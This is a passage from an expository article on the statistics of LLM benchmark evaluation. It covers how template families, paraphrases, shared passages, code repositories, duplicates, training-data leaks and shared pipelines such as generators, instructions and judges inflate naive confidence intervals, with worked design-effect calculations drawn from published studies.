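All these figures come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Qiu cautions that ρ is specific to each pairing of model and benchmark. The experiment shows how badly the naive interval can fail, but evaluators can't assume that the 0.74 applies to a frontier model.

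### 5,180 questions from 118 rules

*DiagnosticIQ* has far larger families and tests much stronger models. Engineers wrote its 118 rules, each of which lists sensor conditions and the faults or repairs a technician should check when those conditions hold. If a rule's condition is "(A or B) and C", a program splits it into two scenarios, "A and C" and "B and C". The program then builds questions from each scenario, using one of the rule's own actions as the right answer and actions from dissimilar rules as the wrong ones. It produced 5,180 questions, about 44 per rule. (The full benchmark also has questions that ask which action does not fit.) Questions from the same rule share its conditions, its right answers and a pool of wrong ones, so a model's results on them are likely to be strongly correlated.

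The paper gives two measures of that correlation, which imply different effective sample sizes. The first is an average intraclass correlation of 0.896, which in Kish's formula gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of about 130. The second is a set of confidence intervals that the researchers calculated with the rule as the unit of analysis. These average ±4.14 points, compared with ±1.28 points for the naive intervals, so they are 3.2 times as wide. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample of about 500.

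When families are similar in size, Kish's formula isn't a bound, although *DiagnosticIQ* describes its result as a looser one. It should give about the same width as the rule-level calculation, as long as ρ is the correlation between two single questions. The formula in the paper's appendix defines ρ that way, but the paper's other figures show that 0.896 can't be that quantity. At 75% accuracy, a right-or-wrong score has a variance of 0.1875, so a ρ of 0.896 would require success rates across rules to have a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. The largest possible value at that accuracy is 43 points, which occurs when a model gets every question right on three quarters of the rules and every question wrong on the rest. The observed standard deviation averaged 22 points, and only 7.3% of rule-model combinations had a success rate of exactly 0% or 100%.

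The likeliest explanation is that 0.896 is the reliability of a rule's average score, which the previous section distinguished from the single-item ρ. Solving the formula given there for ρ, with $R$ as the reliability, gives

$$\rho=\frac{R}{m-(m-1)R}=\frac{0.896}{45-44\times 0.896}\approx 0.16$$

with the paper's rounded figure of 45 questions per rule.

| Basis | Single-item ρ | Design effect | Effective sample |
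|---|---|---|---|
| 0.896 taken as single-item ρ | 0.90 | 40 | 130 |
| 0.896 taken as the reliability of a rule average | 0.16 | 8 | 640 |
| Rule-level intervals 3.2 times as wide | 0.22 | 10 | 500 |

This reconciliation is calculated from the published figures, and the paper's own figure is still 130. The last two rows don't match exactly because the 3.2 is an average over models of very different accuracy, and the rule-level intervals weight every rule equally, however many questions it has. On either basis, the 5,180 questions are equivalent to about a tenth as many independent ones. That loss is large enough that the leading models can't be statistically separated, but it is at most a quarter of the loss implied by the design effect of 40. The rule-level intervals don't depend on the doubtful ρ, so readers can use them as they are.

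A ρ of 0.16 or 0.22 is far below Qiu's 0.74, but the families here are four times as large. The design effect is therefore 8 to 10, at least as large as the 7.7 that Qiu's ρ gives for families of ten.

The paper also takes the uneven results across rules as evidence that models recognise the shape of a rule. For each model, the researchers compared the share of rules with at least 90% accuracy to the share in a simulation where all rules were equally hard. The actual share was higher for every model, by a median factor of 10.2. But this comparison can't distinguish recognition from ordinary differences in difficulty. Some rules may be easy, and a model that works carefully through every condition would also do very well on them. The test with reversed comparison signs is better evidence for recognition. Both explanations raise the correlation between questions from one rule, so the error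 bar doesn't depend on which is right.

### How paraphrase families differ

Items in a template family differ in their facts and usually their answers, while items in a paraphrase family share both. A model that hasn't learned which year a treaty was signed will fail all six paraphrases of the question, apart from lucky guesses. Only how the model interprets the wording can vary, so one might expect paraphrases to be even more strongly correlated than variants of a template.

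In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They then gave each original and its paraphrases to 34 models, always taking the most probable answer to eliminate randomness. On average, a model chose the same option for all six wordings on 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

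A model can choose the same option every time without knowing the answer. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models consistency and accuracy rose together (0.79). Six of the weakest models had almost identical scores, between 22% and 27% on every benchmark, as they would if they always picked the same option number. If a model does that, its six scores in any family are all 1 or all 0, so ρ is 1 even though the model has shown no ability.

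Multiple-choice questions limit how far answers can vary. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions that require a written answer, taken from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, again without random choice of words. Average accuracy over all wordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording. Yet up to 47% of a model's paraphrase families contained conflicting verdicts. On the factual questions, the verdict could be right, wrong or not attempted, so some of these conflicts are between a wrong answer and no answer. Larger models were more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering.

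The changes are easy to miss because gains and losses cancel. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 79.2% on the original wordings and also 79.2% when each problem was graded by the majority result across all its wordings. But the two methods gave different verdicts on 9.7% of the problems.

Faulty paraphrases probably cause some of the conflicts. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic filters removed those that seemed to change the meaning. Even so, human annotators who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that both questions had the same meaning in only 92% to 98% of cases. On GSM8K, averaging over the wordings lowered the scores of all 13 models, strong and weak, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Taking the majority verdict lowered them by much less, at most 3.3 points. A few damaged paraphrases scattered through the set would produce this pattern, because models would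 fail on each one, but their answers to the intact wordings would decide the majority verdict. However, Faghih and colleagues reported even higher agreement and unchanged conclusions after a stricter check with several judges, so damaged paraphrases are unlikely to explain most of the conflicts.

For the error bar, what matters is that paraphrases add no new questions. Suppose a maker adds five paraphrases to each of 1,000 questions and reports a score on 6,000 items. If ρ is 0.7, the effective sample is 1,333, and no number of paraphrases can raise it above 1,429. The naive standard error is too small by a factor of 2.1. The paraphrases are still useful in another way, because they reduce the risk that a score depends on one lucky choice of words for each question. (An instruction that the evaluator puts in front of every item is a different matter, since it can move all families in the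 same direction.)

### When variants split a model's answers

Changing the numbers in a problem often changes its difficulty, even though it isn't supposed to. Długosz and colleagues found that the whole numbers in GSM-Symbolic's variants tend to be larger than those in the 100 original questions. The GSM-Symbolic paper had reported that the range did not increase significantly. To test whether the larger numbers mattered, Długosz and colleagues calculated each problem's digit load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. A problem with the numbers 10 and 1,000 has a digit load of 4.

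Eight models showed a significant change between originals and variants. For four of them, accuracy was lower when the digit load was higher, and adjusting for the load made the change statistically insignificant in four of the eight. The link between load and accuracy disappeared when the models wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic. These models apparently used the right steps but made arithmetic errors.

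Such slips affect a comparison like this one in two ways. Within a template, a model may succeed on a variant with small numbers but fail on one with large numbers, which lowers ρ. The variants also tend to have larger numbers than the originals, which makes them harder on average. This difference in difficulty biases the comparison, and wider error bars don't correct for it.

Kelly and colleagues found that frontier models' answers were even less consistent within families. Their benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each with an original prompt and three slightly changed variants, which might use new names, a different order of clauses or a different picture layout. For the 12 best models, the correlation within families was only 0.09 to 0.20. With four prompts per family, that gives a design effect of 1.3 to 1.6 and an effective sample size of about 340 to 430 prompts.

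The scores for whole families also show that the prompts depend only weakly on one another. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a prompt correctly four times in a row. It would do this for all four prompts in $0.938^4=77.4\%$ of families if the prompts were independent, and in 93.8% if the prompts in a family always passed or failed together. The actual figure was 80.5%, close to what independence would give. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failed attempt had failures on just one prompt.

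Different models often failed the same prompt, though, so the failures weren't random. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three prompts together drew only 11 wrong answers, and a manual check had found nothing wrong with the family. Something in that variant made it hard, although the change was meant to be harmless. Overall, most failures involved prompts with pictures. An AI judge attributed about three quarters of all wrong answers to visual perception errors, and an object hidden behind another in one picture may be in plain view in the next.

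So ρ was 0.74 in one benchmark and at most 0.20 in another, though both consist of small families of items that differ only superficially. Part of the gap comes from the studies' methods. Qiu averaged 16 attempts per problem, which raises ρ, and the selection of prompts for *Humanity's First Exam* probably lowered it. Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it at least once, which removed the easiest prompts and reduced some of the differences between families. Their audit also removed faulty families, which models would have tended to fail as a whole.

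The rest probably comes from the models. Qiu's small model could not solve many of the templates, and a missing ability affects all the variants of a template. The best models in *Humanity's First Exam* answered at least one prompt correctly in almost every family, so their errors were mostly occasional slips on single prompts. If this explanation is right, ρ on a given benchmark may fall as models approach a perfect score, and an old estimate of ρ from a weaker model would then make the interval too wide.

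### Scoring a family as a unit

The correlation within a family is also informative in its own right. Take families of two items and a model with average accuracy $\mu$. The chance that it gets both items of a family right is

$$P(\text{both right})=\mu^2+\rho\,\mu(1-\mu)$$

A model with 80% accuracy answers both of two paraphrases correctly 64% of the time if ρ is 0, 69% if ρ is 0.3 and 80% if ρ is 1. All three models have the same average score, but someone who needs dependable answers would much prefer the last one. For a given accuracy, the correlation that makes the average less precise is the same thing as consistency, which can be seen in a score for whole families but not in a plain average.

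*VAR-MATH* recommends such a score. A model gets credit for a problem only if it solves all of its variants, of which there are up to five. Kelly and colleagues are stricter, requiring four correct attempts at each of the four prompts, or 16 correct answers in all. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly, but on average they met the stricter standard in only 85.8% of families. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on whole families. The gap widens mostly because small error rates compound over 16 answers. The stricter score also combines two kinds of inconsistency. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six of its recorded attempts, and half from prompts on which it sometimes succeeded.

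Counting each family once also corrects the error bar, provided the families are independent. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% on 136 families, the ordinary formula gives an interval of plus or minus 4.5 points. Kelly and colleagues report plus or minus 4.3, from a bootstrap that resamples whole families. Their interval is nearly three times as wide as the plus or minus 1.5 points for the same model's accuracy on single attempts, so scoring by family shows consistency more clearly but gives a less precise estimate.

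All-or-nothing scores depend heavily on the size of the family, since each added variant or attempt can only lower them. A result for five variants can't be compared with one for four variants and 16 answers. The opposite score, which gives credit for at least one right answer in a family, can only rise as the family grows. Faghih and colleagues interpret it as a sign of knowledge that the model has but doesn't always retrieve. In some cases it was 30 points above accuracy on the original wording. Some of that gap probably does reflect such knowledge, but a model that guesses differently each time would also score higher with every extra paraphrase.

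A single faulty answer, or a single wrong decision by the automatic grader, can also make a model fail a whole family. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts, which lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

The plain average on the original wordings may be enough for ranking models. Lunardi and colleagues found that most models scored lower on paraphrases, but the models' order hardly changed. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders) was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. But the 34 models ranged from 24% to 87% in average accuracy, and a high correlation over such a wide range doesn't establish the order of models only a point or two apart.

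## Shared passages, code repositories, duplicates and leaked items

Benchmarks without templates or paraphrases can still contain item families. Twenty questions may concern one passage, dozens of coding tasks may come from one software project, and an exam question may appear twice because the exam board reused it. Correcting for this shared material barely changes the error bar in some benchmarks and triples its length in others.

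### Questions about one passage

Miller calculated naive and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks, DROP, RACE-H and MGSM. The clustered standard error allows for any correlation between items in the same family. DROP consists of questions about short passages, and many of the questions require counting or arithmetic. RACE-H comes from English reading exams for Chinese high-school students. In MGSM, a family is one school mathematics problem in ten languages.

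| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Questions per family | Clustered ÷ naive standard error | Implied ρ | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 2,890 |

Miller gives the counts and the ratios. The last two columns are a calculation from them. The square of the ratio is the design effect, and if all families have the same size $m$, Kish's formula then gives

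$$\rho=\frac{\text{ratio}^2-1}{m-1}$$

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but only about a third of the effective sample size. Family size and ρ contribute about equally to that loss. The ratio would be 1.5 with either RACE-H's small families and DROP's ρ or DROP's large families and RACE-H's ρ. DROP's large families and high ρ together produce a ratio of 3. More questions about the same 588 passages would hardly help, since the effective sample size cannot exceed $k/\rho$, which is about 1,090.

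DROP's true ρ is probably below 0.54, because some passages are likely to have many more questions than others. If the average question belonged to a passage with 25 questions, the ratio of 3.05 would imply a ρ of 0.35. The ratio itself doesn't depend on this assumption, because Miller calculated it from the item scores.

The low ρ on RACE-H may be due as much to the model as to the passages. A naive standard error of 0.46 points on 3,498 right-or-wrong questions corresponds to an accuracy of about 92%. A model that misses so few questions can probably follow almost every passage at least partly, and most of its errors are probably isolated slips. The same calculation for MGSM gives an accuracy of about 75%, so there could be more problems that the model fails in most languages. A weaker model might well have a higher ρ on RACE-H.

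MGSM's ρ is only 0.28, even though all translations of a problem have the same answer. A model may solve a problem in German and misread it in Telugu, and luck on a single attempt weakens the correlation further. Each item belongs to a language as well as a problem, so items can also be grouped by language. Miller's calculation clusters by problem, which suits a claim about these ten languages. For a claim about languages in general, the ten languages would themselves be a very small sample.

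A naive 95% interval would contain the true value about 48% of the time on DROP, 70% on MGSM and 93% on RACE-H, according to the coverage formula. Miller suspects that the intervals for reading benchmarks in Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models have this fault. The report also mistakenly used the formula for right-or-wrong scores on benchmarks that give partial credit, which tends to make the interval too wide. Miller expects the reading intervals to be too narrow on balance.

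### Tasks from one code repository

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. In each task, an AI system receives a repository's code and a description of a problem, and must change the code so that a set of tests passes. Qiu used the public results of 129 systems to measure the share of variance in each system's scores that was between repositories (ρ). The median ρ was only 0.034, and half of the systems had values between 0.024 and 0.049.

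Tasks from the same repository share a codebase, conventions and a test framework. But one may involve a date format and another a database query, so a system's success on the first is weak evidence that it will solve the second. Variants of a template require the same steps, so ρ should be much higher among them.

Some of the remaining correlation arises because some repositories have harder tasks than others. Qiu sorted the tasks into three difficulty levels by how many of the other systems solved them, and removed the differences between levels. The median ρ fell to 0.012. This value is useful to an evaluator who selects tasks with a fixed mix of difficulty. It is too low for anyone who wants to generalize to new repositories, because the difficulty of their tasks is part of the uncertainty.

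Whether a ρ of 0.034 matters depends on the claim. Suppose an evaluator can run only 40 of the 500 tasks to estimate the score on all 500. Qiu found that the naive interval had its full 95% coverage when the 40 tasks were drawn at random from the whole benchmark, and the score had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The standard deviation rose to 9.0 points with 20 tasks from each of two repositories, and coverage fell to 83% with all 40 from one repository. Concentrating the tasks also biased the average by 3 to 4 points, because the procedure gave every eligible repository the same chance of selection, whatever its share of the benchmark.

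A claim about Python projects in general is harder to support, because the sample is then the 12 repositories. Django, a web framework, supplies 231 of the 500 tasks, and by the formula for unequal families it alone raises the design effect to at least 4.6. If the repositories were equally large, with about 42 tasks each, the design effect would be 2.4. At 4.6 or more, the 500 tasks are equivalent to at most about 110 independent ones. For a system that solves 60% of the tasks, the standard error rises from 2.2 points to at least 4.7. The correction can therefore be large even when ρ is small, if the families are this large.

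Qiu's values of ρ also varied between systems, from 0.007 to 0.073 for the middle 90%, and each value is based on only 12 repositories. The median may therefore be far from the true value for a particular system.

### Two null results

In some published checks, allowing for families has changed nothing. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether AI judges, models that grade other models' output, give the same verdict when the grading instruction is reworded. They gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks and measured how much agreement a judge lost under the new wording, compared with a simple repeat of the old one. The first analysis treated items as independent, and the second resampled the items' source records.

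| Task | Items | Source records | Agreement lost (points) | 95% interval, by source record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 250 | 92 documents | 17.9 | 16.7 to 19.1 |
| Factual accuracy | 250 | 125 questions | 5.8 | 4.9 to 6.7 |
| Preferred response | 130 | 68 questions | 5.2 | 4.0 to 6.6 |
| Relevance of passages | 250 | 50 topics | 3.8 | 3.0 to 4.6 |

No interval widened by more than 0.2 points, and no conclusion changed. One reason is that the families are small, as only the relevance task has as many as five items per source. Another is probably that Bellibatlu and colleagues count only changes of verdict, and subtract the changes that occur even without new wording. Every item about one medical topic may be hard for a judge, which would make its accuracy on those items strongly correlated, but much of this shared difficulty cancels out in the subtraction.

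The result is compatible with a ρ above zero. If the interval for relevance widened by 0.2 points, from 1.4 to 1.6, the design effect would be about 1.3 and, with five items per topic, ρ would be roughly 0.08. With fifty items per topic, the same ρ would give a design effect of nearly 5.

An earlier version of this check used the wrong families. The script inferred them from the items' names and treated every item in the factual and preference tasks as a separate source, so the clustered intervals for those two tasks were identical to the naive ones. The dataset already had a field with the correct source, and Bellibatlu and colleagues have since changed the script to stop if it can't read that field. A clustered interval that exactly matches the naive one is a good reason to check the list of families.

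In the same study, dependence between judges did matter. The 25 judges come from eight vendors, and models from the same vendor share training data and methods. Clustering by vendor raised the standard errors by a factor of 1.37 to 1.63. With these larger errors, the researchers could no longer be statistically confident that the loss on two of the four tasks exceeded 2 points, which they had set as the smallest meaningful effect.

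A second null result comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* compares standard errors that treat votes as independent with standard errors that allow any correlation between votes on the same prompt. The median ratio between the two was 1.000, and even the 99th percentile was below 1.001.

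But for the pairs of models in this check, over 99.9% of the prompt groups contained a single vote, and only one group contained two. A group with one vote has no covariances to add, so the two standard errors had to be nearly identical, whatever the real correlation between votes. The check shows that repeated use of a prompt is not a problem in these data. It can't show that the votes are independent, because related prompts can have different IDs, such as the same riddle worded differently by two people or one person's 30 questions about the same programming project.

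### Near-copies in safety benchmarks and exams

Duplicates are the simplest kind of related item, and they often enter a benchmark by accident. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) looked for them in AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests used to test whether models refuse. They scored the similarity of every pair of requests and labelled a request a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other request reached a given threshold.

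At a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's requests were near-identical to another request, and at 0.99 over 11% were. At 0.85, only about 11% of the requests were unique. Golchin and Wetter took an equally large sample of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and nearly 94% of it was unique at the same threshold. The sizes have to match because an item in a larger set is more likely to have a near-duplicate. HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, had far fewer duplicates than AdvBench. At 0.85, 16% of its requests were duplicates, compared with 3.5% in a GSM8K sample of the same size.

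The figure for the 0.95 threshold is more reliable evidence of repetition than the figure for 0.85. Many of the requests contain the same stock phrases, such as "without getting caught", so at 0.85 two requests for help with different crimes might count as duplicates.

Golchin and Wetter argue that one request from a group is enough to test a model on the group's shared harmful intent. For the error bar, this amounts to assuming a ρ of 1. But the audit compared texts, not scores, so it does not establish how often models treat near-copies alike. They also say that duplication makes safety results look too good. Duplication gives the repeated requests more weight, which raises the refusal rate only if models refuse them more often than the rest.

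The audit doesn't give the sizes of the groups either, so AdvBench could contain anywhere from about 58 to 288 distinct requests at a threshold of 0.85. About 57 of the 520 requests are unique at that threshold, and the other 463 could form anywhere from one to 231 groups.

School and professional examiners reuse questions, so a collection of exams from many years contains duplicates. For *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted 629,343 questions from 15 years of Taiwanese national exams. They found that 265,736 (42%) were reprints of a question from an earlier year, and merged these before publishing the benchmark.

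They then ran a similar check on TMMLU+, an older benchmark that draws largely on the same exams. They found 821 groups of duplicates, which account for 1,720 of the benchmark's 23,072 questions. The check sorted the answer options before comparing questions, so it also caught copies that listed the options in a different order. It could not catch questions that an examiner had reworded, so 821 is a minimum.

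The 821 duplicate groups have little effect on the standard error of the overall score. If nearly all the groups are pairs and a model always gets both copies right or both wrong, the design effect is about 1.08 and the naive standard error is 4% too small. Even if 820 groups were pairs and the last one held the remaining 80 questions, the naive standard error would be only 14% too small. It is reasonable to assume that a model gets all copies of a question right or all wrong, since the text is the same and the answer keys contradicted each other in only one of the 821 groups. The error could be larger for a single school subject if the duplicates are concentrated in it.

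### How 200 queries can be worth 82

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the group sizes that are missing for AdvBench, so the loss can be calculated. Part of its framework for measuring dangerous capabilities of language models uses 200 open-ended queries about biology and chemistry. A similarity check found that 38 of these were redundant, leaving 162 distinct queries. All 38 came from a set of 66 queries about laboratory protocols, which formed 28 groups: one each of 12, 9, 7 and 4 queries, four groups of 3, two of 2, and 18 single queries.

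Jin and colleagues conclude that treating the 200 queries as independent makes the interval too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{200/162}=1.11$. This would be right if each group counted once in the average, but in a plain average over the 200 queries, a group of 12 counts 12 times.

If all members of a group always receive the same score, ρ is 1, and the formula for unequal families reduces to the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of queries. The squared sizes of the ten larger groups sum to 334, and the 152 queries without a duplicate add 1 each, which brings the sum to 486. The design effect is $486/200=2.43$. This calculation, which is not in the paper, implies that the naive standard error is too small by a factor of 1.56 and that the 200 queries give about as much information as 82 independent ones. The group of 12 makes up 6% of the queries but contributes 30% of the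 sum (144 of 486).

Deleting the 38 redundant queries, or counting each group once, would raise the effective sample from 82 to 162. Jin and colleagues recalculated their results with each group counted once, and the ranking of the 12 models hardly changed. For that version of the score, the correct factor relative to a naive calculation on 200 queries is 1.11.

The factor of 1.56 is an upper limit, because no two queries are identical. Two may quote the same protocol but ask about different steps, and a model could answer one and refuse the other. With a correlation of ρ within groups, the design effect is $1+1.43\rho$. At a ρ of 0.5, the naive standard error is too small by a factor of 1.31. The published 1.11 would hold for the plain average if ρ were about 0.16. That seems low for near-copies, although the best models had within-family correlations in that range in *Humanity's First Exam*.

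The problem has little practical effect on the published results. For the severity of harmful answers, Jin and colleagues report intervals from a bootstrap that resamples clusters, which is the right kind of method. The problem does affect readers who calculate their own interval from the 200 queries or correct it using the published factor. The paper also does not check its largest component, a bank of 3,773 multiple-choice questions that come partly from exams.

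By the same formula, the design effect for AdvBench depends heavily on the sizes of its groups of near-copies. At the 0.95 threshold, roughly 234 of the 520 requests have a near-copy. If they all come in pairs that always agree, the design effect is 1.45. If they come in groups of ten that always agree, it is about 5. The share of duplicates is the same in both cases, so an audit should also list the group sizes.

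### When a source is in the training data

Benchmark items can also be related through a model's training data. If a passage, problem or repository was in that data, the model may do better on every item derived from it. This contamination correlates results on those items, but more importantly, it biases the score as an estimate of performance on unseen items.

A small model of the process separates the two effects. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the families has leaked, and a leak raises the model's success rate on all items of a family by $g$. If all families were equally hard before, the leak changes the mean score and the variance between families as follows:

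$$\text{bias}=\lambda g,\qquad \text{added variance}=\lambda(1-\lambda)g^2$$

Suppose a test has 1,000 items from 100 templates, and a model solves 70% of unseen items. If 20 templates have leaked and the model solves all of their variants, it scores 76%, which is 6 points too high. The leak also makes results within each template family correlated, with a ρ of about 0.08, so the design effect is 1.7. The naive 95% interval is 73.4% to 78.6%. Allowing for the families widens it to 72.5% to 79.5%, which better reflects the variation between templates but still excludes the true 70%.

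Collecting more data of the same kind makes the problem worse. The new items would have the same rate of leakage, so the interval would narrow but the bias would remain. With ten times as many templates, a fifth of them leaked, the second interval would shrink to about 75% to 77%, still around the wrong value.

A leak doesn't always increase the correlation. If every family has leaked, $\lambda$ is 1 and the added variance is zero. In the example, the model would then score 100% with a standard error of zero, and the bias would be 30 points. A leak can also make the members of a family differ more. Remembering the answer to an original mathematics problem helps a model with a translation of it, but may hurt on a variant with other numbers if the model repeats that answer.

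Like many benchmarks, TMMLU+ has a test portion and smaller portions for training, tuning, and worked examples that an evaluator can put in the prompt. In an audit, Huang and colleagues found 136 of the 20,160 test questions word for word in the other portions, including 22 in the training portion. A developer who uses the training portion therefore trains the model on those 22 test questions, and an evaluator who uses the worked examples may include a test question and its answer in the prompt.

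These copies could have only a small effect on scores. For a model that would otherwise solve 60% of the test questions, answering all 136 correctly would raise the score by about 0.3 points, slightly less than one naive standard error. However, the audit covered only exact copies inside the dataset. The exam papers are public, and a model may have been trained on the same questions from elsewhere on the web, perhaps in a different wording that a search for exact copies would miss. Jin and colleagues note that researchers can check a study's items for duplicates but can't measure from within the study whether those items were in a model's training data.

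A more direct way to estimate the bias is to write new items of the same kind. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K by creating GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems in the same style and of similar difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. At 80% accuracy, the difference between two scores on sets of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the comparison can detect a bias of 8 points but will often miss one of 2. The comparison also depends on the two sets being equally hard. GSM-Symbolic's variants had larger numbers than the originals, and the effect of a difference like that can be mistaken for contamination.

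Public code repositories raise the same concern because their later versions contain the fixes for many old problems. A model trained on Django's code may have seen the solutions to many SWE-bench tasks at once. Qiu's adjustment for difficulty can't rule this out because it measures difficulty by how many other systems solved a task. If most systems run on models that have seen Django's later code, the Django tasks look easy. The drop in ρ from 0.034 to 0.012 may therefore include the effect of a leak shared by the systems.

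## Errors shared by every item and across benchmarks

The corrections so far compare families within a benchmark, which is impossible when every item shares a source. One language model may have written all the questions, the same instruction may precede each of them, and a single AI judge may grade all the answers. A different model, instruction or judge might have moved the whole score by several points, and we can't tell by how much from the item scores alone.

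### A floor under the standard error

Here a pipeline means everything that all the items have in common: the process that generated them, the instruction and the judge. Suppose a model's expected score varies between equally reasonable pipelines with variance $\sigma_P^2$, and items within one pipeline are independent draws with variance $\sigma_I^2$. The variance of the mean score on $n$ items is then

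$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\sigma_P^2+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{n}$$

Only the second term shrinks as the benchmark grows. For a model with 80% accuracy and a pipeline standard deviation of 3 points, the formula gives the following.

| Items | Naive standard error (points) | Actual standard error (points) | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 55% |
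| 10,000 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 7% |

With 100 items, the choice of items still causes more uncertainty than the choice of pipeline. Adding items doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the pipeline, so the actual standard error never falls below 3 points. With 10,000 items, the evaluator reports a margin of error of plus or minus 0.8 points, but the true score falls outside that range four times out of five.

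This is Kish's formula for a benchmark with a single family. The correlation between two items is only $0.03^2/0.16$, or about 0.006, which would be harmless in families of ten. But this family is the whole benchmark, so the effective sample size can't exceed $1/\rho$, or 178 items.

An evaluator can't estimate $\sigma_P^2$ from the benchmark alone. The analysis of variance that estimates $\rho$ divides by the number of families minus one, which is zero here because all the items come from one pipeline and so count as one family. Bootstrapping doesn't help either, since every resample comes from that same pipeline.

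The floor matters only for claims that go beyond one pipeline. A company that will always use the same instruction can ignore other wordings. But the claim that a model can do school mathematics covers questions written by any competent author and given with any clear instruction.

Some shared factors are easier to study than others. Within a benchmark, items are nested in templates, because each item comes from exactly one template. Instructions and judges are crossed with items, because any instruction can precede any item and any judge can grade any answer. An evaluator can therefore measure the effect of changing the instruction or judge while keeping the same items. A generating model is harder to study because replacing it means writing a new set of items.

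### Benchmarks that favour the model that wrote them

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models write benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding, then tested all seven on each benchmark. To adjust for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, and compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a benchmark written by people. The ratio was higher on a model's own questions, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, an increase of 0.103 equals about 6 percentage points of accuracy.

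Wrong answer keys caused most of this self-bias. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when answering the question, and the benchmark counts the answer as right. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong keys. The rest came from each model's choice of topics and, to a lesser extent, its writing style.

In an equal mix of questions from several generators, increasing the number of questions per subject from 50 to 200 left the bias at about 0.021. Increasing the number of generators from three to seven, with the same number of questions, reduced it from 0.031 to 0.008. Most of that reduction occurred because a model's own questions made up a seventh of the mix instead of a third.

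Some models did relatively badly on almost all the generated benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues traced this to contamination, which had raised those models' scores on the human-written questions used for comparison. Human-written benchmarks also come from a pipeline, and their errors affect any comparison with them.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports self-bias in a task without an answer key. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages (Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo), with instructions to vary the topics, lengths and styles. All three models then translated every text into English, and the model that had written a text graded its translations.

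Each model came first on its own benchmark. Claude's average rank, where 1 is best, was 1.12 on its own benchmark, 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT-4.1's. Part of this advantage came from the grading. When an independent translation metric replaced the models as grader, the models' advantage on their own texts shrank from 0.26–0.55 rank places to 0.09–0.24.

Xu and colleagues also bootstrapped the 200 Bemba texts to check that the sample was large enough. A different model came first on each benchmark, and its interval did not overlap with those of the other two models. An evaluator with only one of these benchmarks would therefore have found a statistically clear winner that the other benchmarks did not support.

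The instruction to vary the texts failed because the models write these languages poorly. Over 22% of Gemini's texts, for example, contained long repetitions. A model also translated its own faulty texts better than the other models did. Keeping only the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts reduced the bias for all three.

With open-ended chat prompts in English and Korean, the bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias is mainly a problem in languages in which models are weaker. But GPT-4.1's bias was about the same in English (0.21 places) as in Bemba (0.22), so it can also occur in a widely used language. All three benchmarks ranked three weaker open models in the same order, and none of those models had written any of the texts. The choice of generator matters most when the candidates include the generator itself or models of similar strength.

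### One instruction in front of every item

Rewording a task's instruction affects every item in the task, whereas paraphrasing a single question affects only that question's family. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first large studies of this effect, covering 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million scored answers. For 25 of the tasks, the researchers had a language model write about 200 versions of the instruction and removed the faulty ones by hand. In 15 of those 25, two valid instructions produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by an average of 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

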